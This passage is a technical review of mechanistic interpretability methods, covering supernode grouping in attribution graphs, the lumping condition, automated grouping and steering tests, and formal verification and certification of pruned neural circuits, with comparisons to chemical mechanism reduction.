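Transcoders often split a concept more finely than a researcher would. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because it represents one kind of context in which the word appears. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew, so a smaller transcoder might need less grouping, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

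Other features repeat the same information from layer to layer. In many models, the values in the residual stream grow roughly exponentially with depth, so an early layer's output becomes relatively small unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time a layer amplifies the information, whereas a cross-layer transcoder in effect merges these repeated features during training, as it did with the Copenhagen features.

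### Grouping by hand

In the open-source viewer documented on PyPI, a researcher makes a supernode by holding down the G key and selecting the nodes. Deciding which nodes belong together is harder and depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that fire in similar contexts, sometimes features that promote similar tokens, and sometimes features with similar edges. They generally want the members to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction.

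Features in the same supernode can still differ considerably. The "Michael Jordan" supernode in one graph includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan, and it belongs there only because of what it does on that prompt. Labels can also be wrong, even for addition, which is unusually easy to check because researchers can run a feature on every pair of numbers below 100. One feature responds to pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9, but Ameisen and colleagues at first thought it represented sums ending in 5, because the texts that activated it often continued with such a sum.

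Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*). Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the work by clustering features by their output vectors or edges, but found no automated method sufficient for all the groupings their explanations needed.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their published diagrams account for. The diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt. They also didn't score how coherent the groups are, leaving readers to judge. The errors from merging nodes and from leaving nodes out by hand after pruning are therefore unknown. They say that manual grouping probably loses information, and that it makes prompts harder to compare because different members of the same category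 may be active on each one.

### Edges between supernodes

Once the groups exist, the diagram needs edges between them. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from a source group S to a target group T as

edge(S→T) = Σ ext(t) × [Σ A′(t,s), over nodes s in S] / Σ ext(t)

where the outer sum and the sum in the denominator both run over the nodes t in T. The symbols have these meanings:

- A′(t,s) is the edge from node s to node t, presumably scaled so that the absolute sizes of all the edges into t add up to 1.
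- ext(t) is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside T.

The inner sum is the share of t's input that S supplies. The rest of the formula averages these shares over the members of T, giving more weight to members that take more of their input from outside.

In a constructed example, T contains two features. One gets half its input from S and half from other nodes outside the group, so its ext is 1. The other gets 20% from S and 80% from the first feature, so its ext is 0.2. The edge is

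(1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.45

An ordinary average would give 0.35. The weighting keeps a feature that mainly amplifies its own group from hiding what drives the group.

The result is the share of supernode T's input that comes from supernode S on one prompt. It contains no activations or thresholds, so a researcher can't use it to predict what T would do if S changed. A standard supernode diagram is only a summary, unlike the merged equations in chemistry, which form a smaller network that a chemist can run. To calculate the diagram's merging error, a researcher would first have to add a rule for computing each group from the others.

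### When one node can stand for several

No published work appears to have applied the lumping condition to supernodes, but it carries over with little change. A researcher can replace the members of a group with their sum if every later node outside the group responds to them only through that sum. With a(i) for the activation of member i, a later node t receives

Σ a(i) w(i→t), over all members i

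from the group. This depends only on the sum of the activations if all the members have the same weight to t. The weight may be different for another later node, as long as the members again share it. Requiring only that members push in the same direction is much weaker, since weights of 1 and 100 have the same sign.

Suppose, in a constructed case, that two features determine an output, and a researcher merges them using the average of their weights:

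output = a₁ + 1.2a₂

merged output = 1.1(a₁ + a₂)

| a₁ | a₂ | Output | Merged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

The error is 0.1(a₁ − a₂), so it is zero whenever the two features are equally active. A researcher who checked the grouping on such a prompt would find no error, even though the grouping could be off by 10% on the next prompt.

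The weights show in advance how bad this can get. Activations are never negative, so if the merged node uses the midpoint between the largest and smallest weights, its error is at most

½ × (largest weight − smallest weight) × total activation

Here that is ½ × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4, which is the actual error in the last two rows. The unpruned graph already contains the numbers needed for this check, at least for the features active on its prompt. Extending the check to other prompts is harder because part of each weight depends on where the model attends. But Ameisen and colleagues note that the part that runs directly through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, so a researcher could compare that part once for all the members, including those inactive on the current prompt.

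A weighted sum can sometimes make a merger exact. For the output above, defining the merged node as a₁ + 1.2a₂ works. But if a second output equals a₁ + 0.8a₂, the merged node can't determine it. Activations (a₁, a₂) of (1.2, 0) and (0, 1) both give a merged value of 1.2, but the second output is 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A single weighted sum works only if the members' weights have the same proportions for every later node.

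A later node's threshold does no harm when the merger is exact, because the node still receives the right total. When the merger is approximate, a threshold can turn a small error into a large one. If the output above feeds a feature that passes on its input only above 4.2, activations of (4, 0) should give that feature an input of 4 and leave it off. The merged graph gives it 4.4 and switches it on, so an error of 0.4 becomes an error of 4.4.

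Features in a group can also have different thresholds. Suppose two features receive the same input e, and one passes it on when e is above 0.2 and the other when e is above 0.6. Their sum is 2e when both are on, e when only one is, and 0 when neither is. A merged node with a single incoming weight of 2 gives the correct sum at e = 1, but at e = 0.5 it gives 1 instead of 0.5. A single weight is correct only while the same features stay on. An exact merged node still exists because the sum depends only on e, but its rule has to include both thresholds.

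Merging across layers can also change the structure of the graph. In the earlier per-layer graph, where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, putting each kind in its own group creates a loop that the original graph doesn't have. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026), a theoretical study of causal graphs, points out that arbitrary grouping can introduce new directed connections. For example, if Y affects only A₂, and only A₁ affects X, merging A₁ and A₂ creates a route from Y to X. The lumping condition rules out both mergers, because X responds to A₁ but not A₂, and an early Denmark feature responds to earlier Copenhagen features but not later ones.

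### Automating the grouping

Researchers have since automated the grouping in several ways, which differ in the information they use.

Patel and colleagues' method, published in August 2026, groups features by meaning alone. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. The model then proposes supernodes based on the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or removes groups that seem redundant or irrelevant. It receives no information about a feature's layer or position, or about the edges between features. The method costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

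Probe prompting groups features by when they activate. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, have a language model write four or five variations on the original prompt, and they record where each feature's activation peaks. A feature that peaks on "is" in one prompt could be a detector for that word. But if it peaks on "is", "the" and "as" in other prompts, always just before "capital", it is probably helping the model to say "capital". Fixed rules turn these patterns into four roles:

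- detectors for one word
- detectors for a family of related words
- features that promote a coming word
- features that respond diffusely to a relationship

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The grouping rules use token positions and sometimes layers, but not a feature's edges. Birardi and Paulo tuned the rules' cut-offs on pilot graphs and did not measure how much changing the cut-offs would change the groups.

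On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the method placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting graph scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a human annotation. The human annotator used only 21 features, and keeping more features tends to raise both scores, so this comparison doesn't show that the automatic groups are better.

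ADAG uses a feature's inputs and outputs on the prompts themselves. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, published in April, give each feature two lists of numbers. One estimates how much of its activation comes from each token of the prompt, and the other how much it contributes to each candidate output. For two features, let A be the cosine similarity of their input lists and C that of their output lists, with negative values set to 0. Their overall similarity is

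average of 2AC / (A + C), over the prompts whose graphs contain both features

This is the harmonic mean of A and C, which is low if either one is low. With A = 0.9 and C = 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. A clustering algorithm then divides the features into groups, and the researcher chooses how many groups there are.

Of these methods, ADAG comes closest to meeting the lumping condition. A high C means that two features affect the candidate outputs in nearly the same proportions, as a weighted sum requires. But cosine similarity ignores the size of those effects, so an unweighted sum could still be wrong. C also measures only effects on the final outputs, so two features with a high C could still affect intermediate steps differently.

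### What the causal tests show

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which introduced probe prompting in November 2025, listed ablation, steering and transfers between circuits as future tests. Birardi and Paulo later ran a large test of this kind on Gemma-2-2B. They suppressed the supernodes for one item and amplified those for another to try to switch the model's answer from the first to the second, for example from the capital of Indiana to the capital of Minnesota. They did not hold attention fixed. As a control, they did the same with random features, matched in number and distribution across layers.

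| Question | Pairs tried | Success with supernodes | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These are best-case rates because a pair counts as a success if any of several combinations of supernodes and steering strengths worked, although the random features had the same advantage. Features chosen only for their high influence also did worse than the supernodes on all four questions. With Dallas as the target, the automatic supernodes redirected the answer from 40 of the other 49 states. A human annotation of the Dallas graph did so for 38, random features for none, and the most influential features for at most 6. This is good evidence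 that the supernodes represent the concepts they are named after, at least for two-step factual questions in one small model. The weak result for paintings could come from the grouping, the transcoder or the graph, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the supernodes did, without steering the model towards anything in particular. A fall in the right answer's probability after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a group's label is accurate.

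Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as recalling Texas to get from Dallas to Austin, and their method found a supernode for that step in 97. It missed relevant features in two of the other three, and the pruned graph for the third contained none. Switching the supernodes off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, including on questions that the model had originally got wrong. The increase is more informative because random damage would rarely make the correct answer more likely.

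ADAG's results are more mixed. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into 64 groups, though the method also works with trained features. On the Dallas prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, and removing most groups one at a time hardly changed its top answers. Removing the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", and removing "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%. The groups with little effect may be unimportant, or other groups may compensate when one is removed.

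They also studied a prompt that got the model to give dangerous advice about taking pills in 28% of replies. Switching off a 13-neuron group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and doubling its activation lowered it to 20%. Both changes were in the expected direction, but 21% of replies were incoherent with the group switched off, up from 5% or less.

All these experiments multiply the members of a group by a common factor, as do Ameisen and colleagues' usual supernode tests. They can show that the group matters, but not that its members are interchangeable. In the constructed case with weights of 1 and 1.2, suppose the activations are (2, 2). Multiplying both activations by −1, 0 or 2 changes the true and merged outputs by the same amount, so the merger passes all these tests. But if only a₂ is removed, the true output falls to 2, while the merged graph predicts 2.2. Testing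 the lumping condition therefore requires changing members separately or by different factors.

### Does similar meaning imply similar effect?

Similar inputs are not a reliable basis for merging features into a supernode. Arora and colleagues often saw features with similar inputs push the output in opposite directions. When they applied k-means, a standard clustering method, to the features' combined input and output lists, 10–14% of the pairs it grouped had opposite effects on every candidate output. With the harmonic mean and their preferred form of clustering, this share fell to 0.1% or less. Opposing features are a particular problem in a supernode because their effects partly cancel when a researcher steers the whole group.

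Descriptions also tend to focus on the text near where a feature fires, which may not explain much. Arora and colleagues sampled neurons from each layer of Llama and found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. A feature's effects can also be distant. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the prediction itself.

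Grouping features by description can miss steps in a computation such as addition. When Patel and colleagues ran their method on addition prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. A label such as "numbers ending in 5" could cover both a feature for the endings 6 and 9 and a feature for the sum they produce. Merging those two features would hide the intermediate step the model uses to find the last digit.

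Patel and colleagues' method nevertheless produces groups that score well on the usual measures of interpretability. They gave a language model a supernode's description and asked it to pick out the one member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 81% of the time when their method grouped the top 50 features, compared with 67% for groups made by people and 22% for random groups. On a second test, which asked for the texts that activate the group, the automatic and human-made groups both scored about 82%. But groups score well on these tests when their members have similar descriptions, which is how the method chose them, and neither test measures whether the members have similar effects.

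Grouping by effect has a drawback too, because the groups may not mean anything to a reader. Exact mergers in chemistry can combine species with contrasting functions, as in the yeast model, and a supernode that mixed unrelated ideas with equal weights would be just as hard to name. ADAG's groups are also not sharply separated. Silhouette scores run from −1 to 1 and compare a feature's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group. ADAG's scores were 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

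A nameable group may be worth some numerical error to someone trying to understand a model. Patel and colleagues treat their diagrams as a source of hypotheses, and they annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text to look for surprising behaviour. A second language model narrowed these to ten, and they judged two of those interesting. In one, the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" activated features about rivers, although the prompt never mentions water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. A reader can form this hypothesis without knowing whether the river features have equal weights, and can then test it.

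Names also make it easier to connect circuits from different prompts. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) looks for features that share a supernode across many circuits and treats them as a functional group. In circuits for continuing a sequence, it found one group that helps recognise an opening bracket and another that detects repeated context. Recurring together is better evidence of a shared role than appearing together once, but it doesn't show that one member could replace another.

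The right grouping also depends on the target quantity, as it does in chemistry. The three "Digital" features belong together when the model needs only the word's first letter, but their differences could determine the answer if the question were whether the word is capitalised. A researcher could group features by meaning first, then compare the weights of their connections to the nodes that matter for the question. Any group whose weights have opposite signs, or differ enough to cause more error than the claim allows, should be split.

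## What can be proved about a pruned neural circuit

Most tests of a circuit run it on a finite list of inputs, so they can't rule out a failure on an input outside the list. A proof can cover every input in a region, even when there are infinitely many. Computer scientists already prove such statements about whole neural networks, for example that no tiny change to an image will change the network's answer. Researchers have recently begun to prove them about circuits too.

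### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prune small image-recognition networks and prove a limit on the error. Let f_G(z) be the full network's output on input z, and f_C(z, α) the circuit's output when the parts outside the circuit take the values α. For a tolerance δ, they define two properties:

- A circuit is **input-robust** if |f_C(z, α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z, with α fixed, for instance at zero.
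- A circuit is **patching-robust** if |f_C(x, α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for a given input x and every α that the network produces on some input in Z.

The region is usually the set of all images in which each pixel value is within ε of the corresponding value in a chosen image. The first property contains everything needed to state an error claim. In the main classifier experiments, the target quantity is the logit of the correct class.

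To prove these properties, Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that works out limits on a network's output from limits on its input. A verifier works on a single network, so they join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one. Both parts receive the same input, and the verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the copy instead receives x, the full network receives z, and extra connections carry the values of the non-circuit parts from the full network into the copy. Prescott and Papachristodoulou's error bounds for reaction networks also start by joining the full and reduced networks.

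Joining the full network and the circuit into one network can give a tighter bound on the difference between their outputs. In a constructed example, the full network outputs 2x + 0.1y, the circuit drops y and outputs 2x, and both x and y lie between 0 and 1. If the two outputs are bounded separately, the full network's lies between 0 and 2.1 and the circuit's between 0 and 2, so the bounds allow a difference as large as 2.1. In the joined network, the 2x terms cancel, so the difference is at most 0.1.

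Hadad and colleagues use a greedy search that goes through the components from the last layer to the first and deletes each one if the circuit still meets the condition without it. One version of the search checks the condition only on three images of the same class, and the other proves it for the whole region around those images. A component is a neuron in the digit network and a filter (a small pattern detector) in the others.

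| Task | Components in network | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Size of verified circuit | Time for verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

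The verified circuits all held because their search deleted nothing without a proof. The sampled searches took less than a second on average, but they were a weak baseline because they checked only three unaltered images. A search that checked slightly altered images might have done better. Even so, barely visible changes broke more than half of the sampled circuits on every task.

The tolerances are fairly loose. For digits and objects, δ is 2, and a shift of 2 in one logit changes the odds between that class and any other by a factor of about seven. The condition also ignores the other logits, so a different class could overtake the correct one. In another test on digits, Hadad and colleagues required the correct class to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up. The sampled circuits then averaged 5 neurons and the verified ones 12, a much larger gap than in the table.

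Widening the region soon leaves almost no neurons that can be deleted. When ε rose from 0.01 to 0.05 on digits, the verified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Some of those neurons may have stayed only because a check reached its 45-second time limit.

The patching results look similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting the outside parts to zero or to their averages stayed within tolerance when those parts could take any values from the region. But patching robustness over a small region is a weak condition. If the region contains only x, the outside parts keep their original values and even an empty circuit passes. A small region therefore tests whether the outside parts react to small changes, but those parts could still be essential to the output. On digits, the verified circuit grew from 11 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 23 at ε = 0.05. Wang and colleagues' name-completion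 test is harsher in this respect because it replaces activations with averages from sentences containing other names.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A researcher who has pruned a circuit as far as possible may call it minimal, but the word has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues separate four of them with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Writing ⊕ for XOR, its six components are

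v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. Equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for every input.

- A faithful circuit is **quasi-minimal** if it has at least one component whose removal breaks it. The whole network qualifies because of v₁, even though v₆ does nothing.
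- It is **locally minimal** if removing any single component breaks it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} qualifies, although v₂ and v₃ could go together.
- It is **subset-minimal** if removing any group of components breaks it. The circuit {v₂, v₄} qualifies, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.
- It is **cardinally minimal** if no faithful circuit has fewer components. Only {v₁} qualifies.

Hadad and colleagues use the circuit v₁ to v₅ as their example of quasi-minimality, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.

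The last two circuits, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄}, both match the network's output exactly on every possible input, but they compute it differently. {v₁} copies x₂, while {v₂, v₄} reconstructs x₂ from two values that each depend on x₁. Even a tight bound on output error therefore gives no reason to prefer either circuit as the explanation.

All four definitions concern sufficiency, so a subset-minimal circuit for the earlier toy network keeps only one of the two backups, A and B. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality can keep both. However, *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can pass all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria even when a smaller circuit also passes them, and that removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete.

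### When greedy pruning finds a minimal circuit

One greedy pass checks each component once, and at some point it holds a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeating the pass until nothing more can go gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can then grow with the square of the number of components. Neither search has to reach a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues give a counterexample with an input x between 0 and 1:

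v₁ = max(0, x)

v₂ = max(0, x)

v₃ = x

output = v₁ − v₂ + v₃

The output is x. Removing any one of the three components changes the output, so the search stops with all three, even though v₃ alone would have been enough. The other two components cancel each other, like the features with edges of +5 and −5 in the earlier constructed graph.

One pass of greedy pruning gives a subset-minimal circuit if the condition is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the final circuit still contained a smaller faithful circuit, and take a component c that lies outside the smaller one. When the search tested c, the remaining components included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity, the circuit without c would have been faithful, so the search would have deleted c. The condition in the counterexample is not monotonic, because v₃ alone is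 faithful and adding v₁ makes it unfaithful.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their condition is monotonic under two assumptions. First, the circuit must be both input-robust over Z and patching-robust over a larger region containing Z. Second, if some components take their values from one input in the larger region and others from another, the combination must match what the network does on some input in that region.

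Taken literally, the second assumption fails in almost any network with several layers. The first layer's values determine the second layer's, so values from two different inputs can't be combined in this way unless both inputs produce the same second-layer values. A particular network's condition may still be monotonic, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

Monotonicity would also make it possible to find the smallest circuit by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. In the toy network with backups, {A, B} is a blocking set but {A} and {B} are not. Every faithful circuit includes at least one member of each blocking set, and under monotonicity the smallest selection that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. If the only blocking sets were {D}, {A, B}, and larger groups containing either of them, the smallest circuits would be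 {D, A} and {D, B}. The list of blocking sets would also show that A and B can replace each other, which neither circuit shows.

On the digit network, Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of checks per image. A partial list of blocking sets gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit, again assuming monotonicity. No circuit in their experiments was smaller than this limit, and some greedy circuits were exactly that size.

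### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

This kind of search cannot scale in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study networks made only of MLP layers and show that deciding whether such a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size, for one input, is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is fast, but every known method for finding one can take exponential time. If the circuit must work on all inputs, the problem moves to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, because checking even one proposal requires ruling out failure on every input.

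The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and even if we accept a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. These are worst-case results, so the problem could be easier for real trained networks, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests it isn't.

Quasi-minimal circuits, by contrast, are easy to find for a single input. If neurons are deleted in a fixed order, some deletion must break the circuit, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. Binary search finds such a deletion in about 20 checks for a million neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which deletes components one at a time, is well suited to this easier problem. That would explain why ACDC often finds something useful but leaves in superfluous parts.

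They also identify a query that suits the problem of backups. A researcher can take a small group of components and check whether the model's output is preserved when each subset of the group is removed. The computation required depends mainly on the size of the group, and ten components have only 1,024 subsets. After pruning a graph, a researcher could run this check on the dropped nodes that seem most likely to back each other up.

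### Circuits that stay the same when the data change

A different kind of guarantee concerns the search for a circuit. Circuit-finding methods start from a set of examples, and changing a few examples can change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by running the search 1,000 times, deleting each example with probability p before every run, and counting how often each component appears. A component enters the final circuit if its share of the runs exceeds a threshold τ. The method excludes it if the share is below 1 − τ and abstains otherwise, which also leaves it out. CIRCUS is similar, but varies the pruning thresholds instead of the examples.

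Random deletion is what makes a proof possible. If someone adds, removes or replaces r examples, a run is unaffected when it deletes all the edited ones, which happens with probability pʳ. The edits can therefore change a component's share by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

Solving for r gives the certified number of edits, rounded down:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

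For image models, Anani and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which covers one edit. For language tasks, they delete up to 99% of the examples, which covers up to 59 edits. Their language datasets have 100 prompts, so at the 99% rate a run uses one prompt on average. If the deletions are independent, more than a third of the runs would have no prompts.

The proof shows only that a component keeps a majority of the votes after r edits, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that certified decisions don't change. To be included in the circuit, a component needs a vote share above τ. With the settings for images, one edit could lower a component's share from 0.96 to 0.56. It would keep its majority, but the method would abstain and drop it from the circuit.

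The certificate also does not guarantee that a circuit agrees with the model. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full ResNet-101 network was right 7% of the time, while the certified circuits reached 94%. The circuits therefore do not reproduce the model's behaviour on these images, though Anani and colleagues interpret the difference as better generalisation. They also test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%.

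On language tasks, certification made the circuits smaller without reducing accuracy. For name completion in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit used 13% of the edges and the uncertified one used 30%, and both answered correctly every time on prompts like those used to find them. Having fewer edges that depend on the choice of prompts is an improvement, although a stable circuit can still misdescribe the model.

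### Proofs that rely on an explanation

Proofs can also test whether someone has understood a model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They found from the weights that the models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number they attend to. They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

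Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of how the model works. A second proof splits the model into three paths, one that determines where the model attends, one that copies, and one that bypasses attention. This proof only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers, so it needs about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and it guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. Proofs that use the whole explanation take about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70%.

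The guaranteed accuracy falls because the explanation leaves out parts of the model. A proof has to hold whatever the unexplained parts do, so it assigns them the values that would hurt the model most, rather than zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation". Among proofs of similar length, the bound on accuracy tended to be tighter for models that more closely followed the pattern of giving larger numbers more attention. A proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees can therefore be used together to grade an explanation. Both are needed because running the model on every input gives the tightest bound without explaining how the model works.

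*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method can grade explanations from any source, and cites later studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Wu and colleagues studied networks that learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, so the method has mostly been used on small networks and exact mathematical tasks.

### Why worst-case bounds loosen with depth

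Gross and colleagues had difficulty even with a one-layer model. The model's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation to each matrix had only a small error. But when they assumed that those errors combined in the worst possible way, the upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

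Extra layers make this worse. Suppose each layer adds an error of at most η and at most doubles the error it receives. The error after n layers is then at most (2ⁿ − 1)η, which is 31η after five layers and 4,095η after twelve, the depth of GPT-2 small. This bound grows exponentially, like the one for merged species. In practice, errors from different layers often point in different directions and partly cancel, but a proof can use this only by showing why they must cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, and suggest estimating the typical error instead of proving a bound on the worst case.

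Bounds also loosen when a verifier does not account for how quantities depend on each other. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example with three attention weights that must sum to 1. The first lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Considered separately, the first two could both be 0.5, but the third is at least 0.2, so the total would be at least 1.2. Once the verifier includes the constraint on the sum, the first weight always exceeds the second by at least 0.2.

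### How far verification reaches on transformers

Attention is the main obstacle. It multiplies queries by keys, both of which vary with the input, then converts the resulting scores into shares using an exponential formula called softmax. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) notes that a promising existing bound on query-key products may be too loose for real-world models. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) improves the softmax step by finding the exact minimum of a weighted sum of the shares, but it takes a separate range for each score, which discards any link between the scores. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes work on transformers as sparse so far.

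Zhang and colleagues certify statements about models as large as GPT-2, covering attention as well as outputs. One such statement is that a head keeps attending most to the same token when every number in the prompt's embedding (the list of numbers that represents each token) changes by up to ε. They tested this on two heads that Wang and colleagues had both labelled as detectors of repeated names. At ε = 0.0005, they could certify one head on all 60 prompts and the other on only one. The heads already differed without any perturbation, when the second attended to the expected token on only 36 of the prompts, but the gap in certification was much larger.

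Unlike the bounds on outputs, this is evidence about what a component does internally. But the regions are tiny. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificate covers infinitely many inputs but no other sentence.

The results for GPT-2's first layer are full proofs. For later layers, the method approximates the preceding layers as linear and estimates the remaining error from samples, with a safety factor, so those certificates are weaker than proofs. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per case. A search for counterexamples found none in 91% of cases, so it is unknown whether the claim holds in about half of all cases.

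No published work appears to have verified a pruned attribution graph, but parts of the problem are easier than for a full transformer. With attention and normalisation fixed, the patched copy of the model contains only sums and thresholds, which verifiers handle best. A researcher could join the pruned graph to the patched copy and bound their difference over small changes to the tokens' vectors. But the verifier would have to account for every inactive feature that might switch on, and the dictionary contains millions of features. The largest network in Hadad and colleagues' experiments had only 72 components to choose from. Even a successful proof would bound only the dropping error, not the replacement error.

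## How reduced mechanisms and simplified circuits are tested

Proofs cover only small networks or tiny regions, so researchers mostly rely on tests. A test is more useful when a wrong simplification is more likely to fail it. Combustion chemists choose most of the test conditions before they start reducing a reaction network, while interpretability researchers sometimes choose them after seeing the results.

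### Testing a fuel model outside the conditions used to build it

Niemeyer and Sung (2014), in *Mechanism reduction for multicomponent surrogates*, reduced a 1,389-species Lawrence Livermore model of toluene reference fuel, a mixture of toluene, iso-octane and n-heptane that stands in for gasoline. The target quantity was the ignition delay, and the domain covered starting temperatures of 700 to 1,600 K, pressures of 1 to 20 atmospheres, and mixtures with 0.5 to 1.5 times as much fuel as the oxygen could burn completely. They ran their error-limited loop once with a limit of 10% on the largest relative error and once with 30%, then repeated both reductions for high temperatures only.

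| Starting temperatures | Error limit | Species left | Reactions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700–1,600 K | 10% | 386 | 1,591 |
| 700–1,600 K | 30% | 276 | 936 |
| 1,000–1,600 K | 10% | 199 | 1,011 |
| 1,000–1,600 K | 30% | 173 | 689 |

All four mechanisms stayed within their limits, but this is weak evidence because the loop would have rejected any that did not. Niemeyer and Sung therefore also ran simulations that they had not used in the reduction.

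One was a perfectly stirred reactor, in which fuel and air flow in continuously and mix instantly. The temperature depends on how long the gas stays inside, and the flame goes out if the flow is too fast. The 276-species mechanism predicted the reactor temperature badly under some conditions, especially when there was only half as much fuel as the oxygen could burn. A mechanism for pure toluene failed in a similar way. It was still accurate after the DRGEP stage, so the error came from the sensitivity analysis, which had removed species that mattered in the reactor but hardly affected ignition.

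Protecting more species from removal during the sensitivity analysis produced a 301-species mechanism for the full mixture. Its ignition delays were almost identical to those of the 276-species version, so they could not be used to tell which mechanism was better, but it matched the reactor temperatures closely under every condition tested.

The reduced mechanisms did well in other tests. The 386-species and 301-species mechanisms predicted flame speeds to within 3.8% and 5.5%, and the two high-temperature mechanisms to within 5.4% and 11.2%. In engine simulations, errors in ignition timing stayed below about 2% for the 10% version and 8% for the 30% version.

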